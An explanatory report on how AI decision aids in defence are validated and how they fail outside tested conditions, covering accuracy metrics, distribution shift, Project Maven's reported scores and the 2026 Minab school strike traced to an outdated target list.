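# When AI decision aids in defence and security are used outside the conditions they were tested in

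## What validation shows about a decision aid, and when it stops applying

A decision-support system, or decision aid, is software that informs a human decision without carrying it out. It might label an image, score a person, forecast an event or draft a plan, and a commander, analyst or police officer then decides what to do. Developers usually test such software before anyone relies on it, and report a figure such as "90% accurate". That figure measures how the tool performed on the test cases. How well it predicts the tool's performance in a later war depends on how closely that war resembles the test, and sometimes the two are very different.

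Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace decision aids to the 1970s, when they relied heavily on intricate decision trees. Some aids are simpler, such as a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*). Anyone can check such a formula by hand. Newer systems use machine learning, which extracts statistical patterns from large amounts of past data, and the resulting rule is often too complex for a person to read. Buyers of these systems have to rely mainly on test results.

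*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the tasks that governments and vendors have proposed for these tools into situational awareness, planning and prediction. Situational awareness means describing the present. For example, MetaConstellation, a product of the American software company Palantir, runs image-recognition models over satellite and other sensor data to detect and track vehicles. For planning, the US Department of War launched "Agent Network" in June 2026, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. For prediction, Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) forecast which parts of the A-10C attack aircraft would fail, so that a unit could pack the right spares for 30 days away from its depot. Their work appears in the predictive-maintenance volume of *Understanding the Limits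 of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a series from the research organisation RAND.

In practice the categories overlap. During the 2026 war on Iran, the US military struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI tools to synthesise intelligence, help rank targets and build strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). This combines description and planning in one chain, so errors in the description carry over into the planning.

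In forecasts of violence, an onset is the start of violence or unrest where there was none. A baseline is a simple rule that a forecast must beat to be useful, such as "next month will be like this month". That rule is right very often, because most wars under way this month will still be under way next month, but it misses every onset.

### What a test can support

Validation here means measuring how well a tool does its intended task on cases it was not built from. The US standards agency NIST uses a more formal definition in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which requires confirming, with objective evidence, that the tool meets the requirements of "a specific intended use". A tool is therefore always validated for a certain task, in certain places and seasons, with certain sensors, and on certain people or events. These are its validation conditions.

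The domain of validity is the range of conditions over which the measured performance can be expected to hold. It is normally wider than the validation conditions, because a test is useful only if its results extend beyond the exact conditions tested. If a vehicle detector did well over the same countryside in June and in August, it will very probably do well there in July, but the same performance can't be assumed in January, when there is snow on the ground and the trees are bare.

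Someone has to argue that results obtained under test conditions will hold in the field. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe the full structure as a claim about the fielded system, the evidence from testing, and an argument that connects the two. The evidence comes from one version of the system, tested under particular conditions, at sampled points and with particular measures, and it supports the claim only as far as each of these matches the operation. An organisation can run every test on its checklist and still have no good argument connecting the results to the fielded system.

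Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, draw a stricter rule from the testing of self-driving cars, which is that a claim about a system's performance should include the conditions in which it was tested. Under that rule, "finds 92% of missile launchers" is incomplete and would need to be something like "finds 92% of missile launchers in clear daylight over European farmland", which somebody could check.

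A good score can mislead in two ways. It may measure something other than what the user cares about, or it may measure the right thing but fail to carry over to new conditions. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) uses the standard terms for these problems, construct validity and external validity, and illustrates the first with arrest records. These records reflect how people offend, but also where police patrol, whom they notice and what they write down. A model could predict arrests very accurately in every city and every year without anyone having shown that it measures how dangerous a person is.

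The aircraft spares have the opposite trouble. A failed part is a failed part, and there is little doubt that the score measures what the squadron wants to know. But the records come from peacetime flying, and Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear whether packages built on them would be adequate in a war. More peacetime data would not settle that, just as more arrest data would not settle what an arrest means. (A score can also be wrong on its own terms, through leakage: information from the test cases reaches the model while its developers build it, and the test result comes out too high.)

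### Reading the scores

One small table is enough to calculate most of the figures that developers report. In this invented example, a tool examines aerial images of 500 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers and 400 are lorries, and gives each vehicle a probability of being a launcher.

| Probability given by the tool | Launchers | Lorries | Actual share of launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72 | 8 | 90% |
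| 50% | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 2% | 8 | 372 | 2% |
| All vehicles | 100 | 400 | 20% |

The base rate is the share of all cases examined that are of the kind sought, here 20%. The user turns probabilities into flags by picking a threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the tool flags 120 vehicles, of which 92 are launchers.

- Recall is the share of real cases that the tool flags: 92 of 100, or 92%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real: 92 of 120, or about 77%.
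- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the tool wrongly flags: 28 of 400, or 7%.

People often confuse recall with precision, and that mistake can lead to a strike on an ordinary lorry. The tool here finds 92% of launchers (its recall), but launchers make up less than 92% of the vehicles it flags (its precision). Raising the threshold to 90% lifts precision to 90% and cuts the false-positive rate to 2%, but recall drops to 72%. Which setting is better depends on how bad a missed launcher would be compared with a wrong strike, and testing can't settle that.

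Accuracy, the share of all cases that the tool gets right, is 93% at the 50% threshold, but a tool that never flagged anything would still score 80%.

AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen real case above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table contains 100 × 400 = 40,000 pairs of one launcher and one lorry. The launcher has the higher score in 35,664 of them, and the two tie in 3,952. Counting each tie as half gives 37,640 out of 40,000, an AUC of 0.94.

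A tool is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the target is present. The last column shows that this tool is well calibrated, since half of the vehicles in its 50% band are launchers. AUC does not measure calibration. If a programmer halved every probability in the first column, the vehicles would stay in the same order and the AUC would not change, but vehicles given a 45% probability would be launchers 90% of the time.

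### How conditions change

Write x for what the tool receives (an image, a set of phone records, a month of news reports) and y for the truth it is supposed to get at. The chance of meeting a given x together with a given y is their joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The joint distribution of inputs and true answers is the product of how often each kind of input occurs and how likely each true answer is given that input. A test score is an average over this distribution in the test set. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution in the test set and the one in use.

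In the simplest case, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct outputs, p(y|x), does not. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives the classic military examples. An image classifier trained on winter or European scenes is used to find tanks in a desert, or one trained on sharp images receives only blurred ones in combat. The correct label for a tank is still "tank", but the classifier was not trained on images like these.

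Splitting the same joint distribution the other way, as p(y) p(x|y), makes a change in base rate easier to see. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines this label shift as a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same. For example, if the enemy moves half its launchers out of the sector and lorries replace them on the roads, launchers might fall from 20% of vehicles to 10%, while each remaining launcher looks as it did before. Recall, the false-positive rate and AUC therefore stay the same, but precision falls and the tool is no longer calibrated. Only about 31% of the vehicles in its 50% band are now launchers. An analyst who knows the new base rate can correct for this with simple arithmetic, though the fall in precision becomes severe when real cases are very rare.

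Concept drift is worse. Here the same inputs come to imply different outcomes. Imagine that a brigade's radio traffic has always gone quiet when its soldiers stood down to rest, and that a warning tool has picked up the pattern. The brigade's commander then learns that someone is listening and orders radio silence before every attack. The tool receives exactly the quiet it received before, and quiet now means danger. (A change in base rate also moves p(y|x), as the 31% shows. What marks concept drift is that no recount of how common attacks are would repair the tool, because attacks themselves now look different.)

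These kinds of shift differ in how soon anyone can notice them. A change in the inputs can be detected at once, even if nobody knows the correct answer for any of them. Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024), in the cybersecurity volume of the RAND series, recommend standard statistical checks such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how much two samples of data differ. Such a check, applied only to the inputs, would not flag the radio traffic. Detecting concept drift requires comparing the tool's outputs with what happened, and in the radio case the first chance to do that comes when there is an attack.

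Steier and colleagues also propose testing a model on successive segments of a dataset to estimate how fast its performance decays, and so its "shelf life" before it needs complete retraining. They study network intrusions and malware, where attackers constantly change their methods. They found that recency matters as well as data quality. If only recent data are useful, there are fewer data to train on, which limits how good the model can get.

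### A detector in fog

How much damage can a change in inputs do alone? Take a detector that names the type of vehicle in an image. It is right 95% of the time in clear air and 40% of the time in fog. The testers assemble a set in which 10% of the images have fog:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%

They report 89.5%, and the figure is honest. Then a unit takes the detector into a season in which 90% of the images have fog:

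0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 40% = 45.5%

The score has fallen by 44 points because a larger share of cases now occur in fog. The software is unchanged and performs as it did before in both clear air and fog. In general, the score is 95 minus 55 times the share of cases in fog, so each increase of a tenth in that share lowers the score by 5.5 points.

A commander could have done this calculation with a weather forecast and the two separate figures, but not with the forecast and the 89.5% alone. NIST says that accuracy measurements should always come with realistic test sets representative of expected use, and that they may include separate results for different segments of the data. The separate results are probably more useful than the representative average to a force that cannot know where it will fight next, because nobody can say in advance which conditions the average should represent.

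The separate figures can also be unreliable. If the test set held 200 images, only 20 of them had fog, so the 40% rests on eight correct answers. Three more correct by chance would have raised it to 55%, and the prediction for the foggy season from 45.5% to 59%. A condition that is rare in the test gets a poor estimate, and if that condition is common in use, the estimate largely determines the prediction. If the test contained no sandstorms, there is no figure for them.

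Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn against counting on the detector's confidence to drop whenever its accuracy does, because classifiers can report wrong answers with high confidence. They add that there are generally no tools yet that detect such failures automatically or warn the operator.

The fog example also assumes that the tool stays the same, which the newest planning tools may not. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and compared the assumptions behind them with how AI agents work. An agent that keeps a memory between sessions can change from one week to the next, even if no one has declared a change. It may also choose its own sources and tools while running, so it can end up in the field in a configuration the testers never saw. They conclude that testers can still make narrow claims about such systems, with declared limits, provided the testing methods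 mature, and that part of the evidence has to come from monitoring in service.

### Scope, data and human use

Probasco, Burtell, Helen Toner and Tim Rudner wrote for the officer who has to decide whether to switch on a decision aid. Their 2024 paper and its longer version for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), set out three questions about any such tool: whether its scope is well defined, whether the data support its conclusions, and what the human and the machine can do together, as a single system, in the given setting.

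In a commander's terms, a tool's domain of validity is its scope. A tool that works out what a sniper can and cannot see from a given spot has a narrow scope, which its users are unlikely to exceed. A chatbot has a broad scope, which its users are more likely to exceed. Probasco and colleagues describe early products that vendors presented as an all-purpose "battle buddy", able to identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft courses of action and send commands to a drone. A text box does not show the operator which of those tasks anyone has validated. Scope also includes the user. A summariser that works well for a trained intelligence officer may be unsafe for a senior commander, who lacks the background to spot what it has missed or made up.

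They ask for extra scrutiny of any tool that predicts, unless the prediction rests on well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data. Predicting where a ballistic missile will land meets that standard, but predicting an uprising does not. They compare this with weather, which follows known physics and has long been observed with good instruments, yet can be forecast reliably for only a week or so. Human decisions are more complex and less well understood, and nobody can observe an intention directly. Social media posts are a poor substitute, because the people who post are not a fair sample and may not do what they write. Data on posts and prices are plentiful, but there have been hundreds of uprisings at most, so a tool has few past cases to learn from.

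Some of the uncertainty would remain even with perfect data. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a fair coin. Many flips will confirm that heads comes up half the time, but no number of flips helps predict the next one. A forecast of 50% for every flip is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5. An opponent who chooses a move to be unpredictable is at least as hard to forecast.

They suggest that a system could report that unrest followed within a given number of weeks in 90% of past cases with the same indicators, instead of displaying "there is a 90% chance of an uprising". They prefer this wording because it presents a record rather than a verdict. It also identifies the cases it draws on, so an analyst can ask whether the current country resembles those in the past cases. But a hurried reader will take the two statements to mean the same thing, and concept drift makes both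 unreliable.

Armies have long used campaign models such as TACWAR, THUNDER and STORM, which simulate a whole operation. Probasco and colleagues, citing a 2022 literature review, report that few tactical or operational models not based on physics have been adequately validated. Staffs use such models anyway to structure a decision or challenge a commander's assumptions, which is defensible as long as no one treats the output as a forecast.

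One attempt at validation shows why it is so rare. *Automated Support for Battle Operational-Strategic Decision-Making* (2021), a Spanish doctoral thesis, tests a model of battle losses against the battles of Crete, Iwo Jima and Kursk, which is more testing than most such models get. The thesis then argues, in a single sentence, that the results extend to present-day land combat because that mode of fighting has not essentially changed since the Second World War. The use of drones alone is a reason to doubt this.

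The main concern about human use is automation bias, the tendency to assume that the machine is right even when one's own senses indicate otherwise. If a tool was tested with an analyst checking every flag, the analyst's attention was one of the validation conditions. An organisation that later cuts staff or the time allowed for each decision is using the tool outside its domain of validity, even if the software is unchanged.

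The framework lists questions to ask but sets no thresholds, and it supports its warnings mostly with illustrations rather than measured drops in performance. Physical and human factors are also harder to separate than they seem, since the spares forecast depends on both metal fatigue and how hard pilots fly in a war. On peacetime data, Zhang and colleagues found that their spares forecasting model predicted failures better than the Air Force's existing method and was much more cost-effective, although simply updating the old method with data came quite close.

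The weakest step in Probasco and colleagues' argument is the claim that traditional intelligence analysis is more valuable than an AI tool where observations are scarce. This may well be true, since an analyst can draw on a rich knowledge of one country. But the analyst has the same few hundred uprisings to learn from, and Probasco and colleagues cite no direct comparison. Their practical advice does not depend on this claim. They recommend that a commander authorise a tool for a stated time, place and context, keep that decision reversible, and withdraw the tool when conditions change in ways that would affect its performance.

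## Recognising targets in images: the Air Force test and Project Maven

In December 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a recent test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well at first, when one sensor gave it slanting views of a lone surface-to-surface missile. It then had to find several missiles using data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" in this second case.

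The 90% in that headline is the confidence that the program attached to its own answers while getting three out of four wrong, not its accuracy on an earlier test. Defense One gives no accuracy figure for the first set of images. The program therefore failed in calibration as well as accuracy. An analyst who trusted that confidence would have expected 18 out of 20 answers to be right and found 5. Simpson thought the misplaced confidence more worrying than the low accuracy, which is understandable because an analyst can at least set aside answers that come with low confidence.

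The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed between the two sets, which is more than the "subtle tweak" Defense One describes. Because they changed together, the public account can't show which of them made performance worse. Simpson did not say how many images the test used or what counted as a right answer. He plausibly blamed the training data, but his account is one official's summary of an unpublished test.

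### Maven's reported accuracy

Several more cases come from the use of Project Maven in operations. The Pentagon started the project in April 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically, and later extended it to satellite images. Its detections now feed the Maven Smart System, a platform for choosing and striking targets.

None of the public accuracy figures for Project Maven comes from a published test. The earliest are in Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), which draws on an interview with Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the project's director. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, compares the software with human analysts. The others come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote the book *Project Maven* (2026). She gave some of them in an interview with The Wire China, and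 *The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026), a review of her book, gives more.

| When | Where | Reported score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017, first days | Drone video, first deployment | About 60% | Government Executive |
| December 2017, just over a week in | Same deployment, after updates | About 80% | Government Executive |
| No exact date; apparently before 2022 | Afghanistan | 70% | *The AI that transformed American warfare* |
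| No exact date; apparently before 2022 | Philippines | 30%, or "30 percent accuracy or lower" | *The AI that transformed American warfare*; The Wire China |
| Early 2022 | Ukraine | 10–30% | The Wire China |
| Reported in 2024 | Tests with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps | About 60%, against 84% for human analysts | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |

None of the sources says whether its scores are for recall or precision, so the scores may not all measure the same thing. A score of 60% could mean that the software misses four in ten objects (recall) or that four in ten of the boxes it draws on the screen are wrong (precision).

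The 2017 figures also seem high compared with what Manson found later. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of her book, reports that the first special operators to receive the software found it useless and disconnected it. Even after it had begun to help them, more than half of its detections were wrong. In Somalia in 2017, it labelled clouds as flying school buses. Both accounts could be true if they describe different weeks, but the higher figures came out while the project's leaders were presenting it to the press as a success.

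The comparison with analysts also needs care. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team found it hard to say whether the software was better or worse than people, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The team also thought the comparison unfair, because software can scan far more ground than any person and then pass what it finds to a person to check. One anecdote gives this view some support. Just before a drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view, while Maven found him in under a second on the same video. But a tool that finds one shepherd quickly may still miss many others.

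Newer official figures are about speed. In *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (Defense One, 2025), Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, who headed the agency that runs Maven's image recognition, said the delay between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80%. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a detailed 2026 explainer, reports large gains in targeting speed but gives no recognition accuracy. No more recent accuracy figure seems to be public. Manson's descriptions from 2026 are mixed. She told The Wire China that the software can pick out a Chinese destroyer, but that accuracy at sea is still lower than anyone would want and that a drop of spray can interrupt tracking on a boat with one camera. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she said target recognition on board drones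 had not been successful.

Image models have improved greatly since 2022, so the percentages in the table are probably a poor guide to Maven's scores today. They are better evidence of how far scores can fall when the location changes, with a drop of 40 points between Afghanistan and the Philippines.

A system can also detect an object correctly without establishing that it is a valid target. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, recounts the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in October 2019. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. By the survivor's account, the three men inside were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. Two died, and the survivor, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. A recognition score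 would count this detection as a success because there was a vehicle, but none of the scores in the table measures whether the people inside were fighters. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate.

### Why a recogniser fails on new scenes

Developers train a recogniser by showing it labelled images and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that the correct label gets a higher score. This makes the recogniser rely on whatever features separate the labels in those images, whether or not they are part of the vehicle.

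If every launcher in the training images stood on a sandy track and every lorry on tarmac, a recogniser could label every image correctly from the ground alone. It would make no errors for training to correct, so nothing would push it to use the missile instead. Testing it on held-back images from the same footage would not reveal the problem, because the launchers there would also be on sand. But it would label a launcher on a motorway as a lorry. In real training sets, objects and backgrounds rarely match this perfectly, so real recognisers mostly rely on a mixture of the object and its surroundings.

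It is hard to say how much of Maven's trouble came from unfamiliar backgrounds. *The AI that transformed American warfare* attributes the drop in performance in the Philippines to people walking in front of thick green jungle, where earlier images had shown dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that the objects were different too. Shanahan, explaining the weak first days in 2017, mentioned more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals that were absent from the training videos. These accounts are consistent with the software relying on background cues, but testing this properly would require placing the same vehicles on different backgrounds and measuring the change. If the Pentagon has done that for Maven, it has not published the result.

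A classifier can also go wrong because it has to choose from the labels its developers gave it. A 2017 account by the US Department of War put Maven's initial list at 38 classes of objects. If a list contains "tank" but not "wrecked tank", the classifier has to label a burnt-out hull as a tank or as something else on the list. Something like this may have happened in Ukraine, where, by Manson's account, the software could not tell tanks that had lost their turrets from intact ones. It was therefore no use for judging whether a strike had worked, and a commander could waste a second missile on a wreck. Software that searches a whole scene can usually report that it found no objects, but it learned to recognise empty background from its training images, so it may mistake an unfamiliar kind of cloud for an object.

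The software then has to state a confidence. Most classifiers give each label a score, z, and convert the scores with a formula called softmax:

confidence in label k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n))

The classifier raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total so that the confidences add up to 100%. For example, a classifier with three labels might give a clear picture of a tank scores of 5 for "tank", 2 for "lorry" and 1 for "car". The powers of e are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so the confidence in "tank" is 148.4 / 158.5, or 94%. A piece of farm machinery of a kind that was not in the training images might match every label less well and score 3, 0 and −1. The powers are then 20.1, 1 and 0.4, and the confidence in "tank" is again 94%.

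The formula uses only the gaps between the scores. All three scores fell by two, which was a sign that the object fitted nothing on the list, but the gaps stayed the same and so did the confidence. Unfamiliar images often do change the gaps and lower the confidence, but this isn't guaranteed, because training adjusted the scores only on familiar images. Simpson did not explain how the Air Force program calculated its confidence, but this mechanism would produce what he described.

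Researchers have measured the effect on public data for years. Ovadia and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested models on increasingly blurred or otherwise degraded images and found that both calibration and accuracy got worse. Adjusting the models' confidence scores using ordinary test images, a common remedy, helped much less once the images changed. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked best, though its performance also declined. WILDS, a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, instead used real changes, such as new hospitals, new wildlife cameras and satellite images from later years. Models scored substantially lower under the new conditions, and training methods designed to prevent this did not close the gap.

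Later results on confidence are more encouraging. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) compared older and current image models on degraded and difficult photographs. The older models' calibration worsened, as expected. The newer models were better calibrated on the difficult photographs than on ordinary ones, which can happen when an underconfident model's accuracy falls closer to its confidence. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) trained 420 models and found that averaging several of them still helps, especially when each starts from a large pretrained model. A gap of 65 points between confidence and accuracy is therefore probably not typical of a good current model. However, these results are averages over public photographs, and a military user would want the same measurement on their own sensor and targets. Better calibration also would not improve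 accuracy. A recogniser that is right 25% of the time would not find more missiles by correctly reporting 25% confidence.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

If a recogniser can't be relied on outside familiar conditions, the next best thing is a warning when it is operating outside them. Software can try to provide this warning in several ways.

The simplest safeguard is a confidence threshold, which hides any answer below, say, 80% confidence. This works when unfamiliar images produce low confidence, but it fails in the case Simpson described, because answers with 90% confidence are still shown. Raising the threshold to 95% would have hidden those answers, but also every correct answer between 80% and 95% on familiar images. Nobody could have known to choose 95% before seeing the overhead images.

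Another method measures how far a new image is from the training data. The recogniser turns each image into a long list of numbers that summarises its content. The software compares a new image's list with those of the training images and raises an alarm if none is close. Unlike softmax, this method can detect that an object matches nothing well. But the list mainly preserves what helped to tell the training labels apart. If turrets never mattered for that, because every tank had one, the list for a tank without a turret may be so close to those of intact tanks that the software raises no alarm. The method also raises false alarms when a harmless change, such as fresh paint, puts an easily recognisable lorry far from all the training images.

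A third approach trains several models from different random starting points and treats disagreement between them as a warning. The models tend to give different answers when the training data left the answer open, but there is no warning if they all learned the same wrong rule. For example, five recognisers trained on launchers in sand may all call the launcher on the motorway a lorry. Running five models also takes about five times the computing power of running one, which is a problem on a small drone.

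Combining the methods catches more unfamiliar images, because each method misses some that others catch. Even a perfect alarm would have limits, since the system may still read an unfamiliar image correctly. In the first snowy weeks of the war in Ukraine, such an alarm would have flagged nearly every image. That warning would have been valuable, but it would have sent the analysts back to searching by eye.

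### Searching for the conditions that cause errors

Testers want to find the conditions in which a system performs badly before it is deployed. They now do this largely by hand, looking through misclassified images for something the errors share. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried to speed this up with vision-language models, which learn from images and text together.

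Their method first runs a classifier on labelled test images and records which answers are wrong. A vision-language model turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images with similar content get similar lists. The software then subtracts the average embedding of the image's class, which is meant to remove the vehicle and leave its surroundings. It groups what remains by similarity and passes ten images from each group to a second model, GPT-5 mini, which describes in five terms what they have in common. If a group described as "snow" had many errors, the tester would know to investigate that condition.

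The team first tried the method on photographs of dogs, because such photographs are plentiful and show the animals in very varied surroundings. The classifier named the breed correctly in 90% of 887 test images. The method found one group of images, with cluttered backgrounds and blur, on which the classifier's accuracy fell to 71%. However, that group contained only 14 images, and the method left more than half of all the images ungrouped. It did better in a second trial, in which the team added artificial rain, snow, blur and blacked-out areas, cutting the classifier's accuracy to 38%. The method sorted every image into one of three groups that largely matched the type of damage, and the descriptions mostly fitted.

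Military vehicles proved harder. The team took 289 images of vehicles from three public videos from Ukraine and tested a general-purpose model that had no special training for the task. It was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third. The pooled accuracy was roughly 78%, which would have hidden the poor result on the second video. The method put nearly all of the second video's images into one group, on which the model was 44% accurate. But GPT-5 mini described the group as "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting" and left out the obvious fault, the poor picture quality. The other groups also matched the videos closely, so a tester could have learned as much by sorting the images by file name.

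The subtraction step may explain part of this. Averaging a class cancels out the surroundings only if they vary. If every T-72 tank in the set stands in snow, the average T-72 includes the snow, and subtracting it removes the condition that the tester is looking for. Alblas and colleagues found signs that the embeddings of military vehicles included information about their surroundings, but could not separate this from another possible cause, that few military vehicles appear in the training data of vision-language models.

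Three videos are very little evidence, and the study has no numerical measure of whether a description would help a tester. For the Ukrainian images, the same model was both the classifier under test and the source of the embeddings, so both could miss the same things. The method can also only find conditions present in the labelled test images. Alblas and colleagues conclude that it isn't ready to replace human testers but could eventually help them work faster, which seems about right. The paper's accuracy figures are arguably more useful than the method, because they are a recent, published measurement of how much a modern model's accuracy can vary within a single war.

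### Retraining on local images

In December 2017, Maven's engineers raised the software's accuracy from about 60% to about 80% by updating it six times in about eight days at its first location. Shanahan concluded that the first five days of any deployment should include this kind of adjustment. On that view, it would be unfair to judge the software by a low initial score in a new place.

Ukraine was a harder test of the idea. In the Carnegie podcast, Manson describes American officers phoning Microsoft and Amazon to demand better algorithms, which were retrained overnight. Getting new images took longer, because the US had to redirect satellites to photograph Russian vehicles, including the long column of tanks on the road to Kyiv. Scores then "started to come back up", she told The Wire China, but she did not say how far. According to Kraus, by May 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps was often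 passing Maven's finds to the Ukrainians, with a record of 267 in a day. The invasion had begun on 24 February, so useful output on this scale took up to about three months, and the software was at its weakest in the opening days.

The 267 finds in a day do not show that accuracy had recovered, because people had checked them first. According to *The AI that transformed American warfare*, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. At that rate, someone would have to reject 1,000 false detections over 100 square kilometres. A higher score after retraining also needs checking. If the test images show the same column of tanks as the training images, a problem known as leakage, the score may not apply to the next column.

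Labelling takes the most work. People labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for Maven's first training sets, and the team wanted a million by the end of January 2018, as Allen (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. It needed so many because altitude, viewing angle, resolution and crowding all vary. According to *The AI that transformed American warfare*, a single algorithm needs perhaps 10,000 images. If these were split evenly across five terrains, four viewing angles and three kinds of weather, each of the 60 combinations would have about 167 images, before any division by type of vehicle.

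Maven struggled to find people to label images. It first used volunteers from the armed services, whose labels were inconsistent and who sometimes wrote expletives on the images. Goodfellow Air Force Base's *Goodfellow participates in training AI* describes a contest across the Defense Department to label a million objects, with a $25,000 prize. The agency that oversees Maven's image recognition now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone, according to Manson.

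Developers can't buy images of equipment that nobody has photographed. Discussing Simpson's missiles, Defense One noted that pictures of pedestrians are far easier to get than pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles. Developers can generate synthetic images to fill the gap, but these must resemble real equipment in whatever features the recogniser ends up using, and nobody knows those features in advance. Some real data is also routinely deleted. When the Maven team wanted to train software to find submarines, it discovered that the Navy wiped its patrol aircraft's hard drives after every mission.

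In the Pacific, the US began a large effort in 2023 to photograph Chinese ships so that retraining would not have to wait for a war. This work produced the recogniser that can pick out a destroyer, but accuracy was disappointing, as Manson describes, despite an enormous amount of data. In 2025 Whitworth's agency was also testing a system that lets troops build their own models from the data their drones and hand-held sensors collect. That could shorten the wait for local data considerably, but a unit would also need to set aside enough labelled images to test its model.

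## Outdated target data: the Minab school strike of 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the south-eastern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The problem was an existing target list that still identified the school as part of a naval base. Image recognition probably had little to do with the strike. Maven's accuracy drops below 30% in bad weather, according to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, but the sky over Minab was clear and the school was a fixed building already on the list.

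### What Maven Smart System does

Palantir's Maven Smart System puts intelligence from many sources on one map. CSIS reports that in 2024 US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources for it. Such a map can combine drone video, radar, satellite images, intercepted signals and documents. Analysts previously had to collect this material from separate systems, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven in its early years, estimated that they spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

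When an image-recognition model finds a possible target in a video feed, a yellow box appears around it. The user selects the box, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike the target, comparing their distance, fuel needs and time to strike. The user then picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program.

Large language models, so far Anthropic's Claude, summarise documents and answer questions about the data. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson, reports that the models raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. Accounts differ on whether Claude also proposes targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day of the war. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but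 works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

People still confirm the software's labels, and commanders decide what to strike. For a fixed site such as the Minab base, people also do most of the earlier work. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure for these "deliberate" targets. Centcom keeps a target list that the US has compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail, so the software best placed to notice a new wall would run only if a person was already suspicious. It is unclear whether anyone requested this comparison for Minab.

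### How the school stayed on the list

The entry in the target database had once been correct. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside the compound of a Revolutionary Guard base. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance.

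More signs of the change followed. An image from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises Bloomberg's September investigation of the strike. The school also had a colourful website, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

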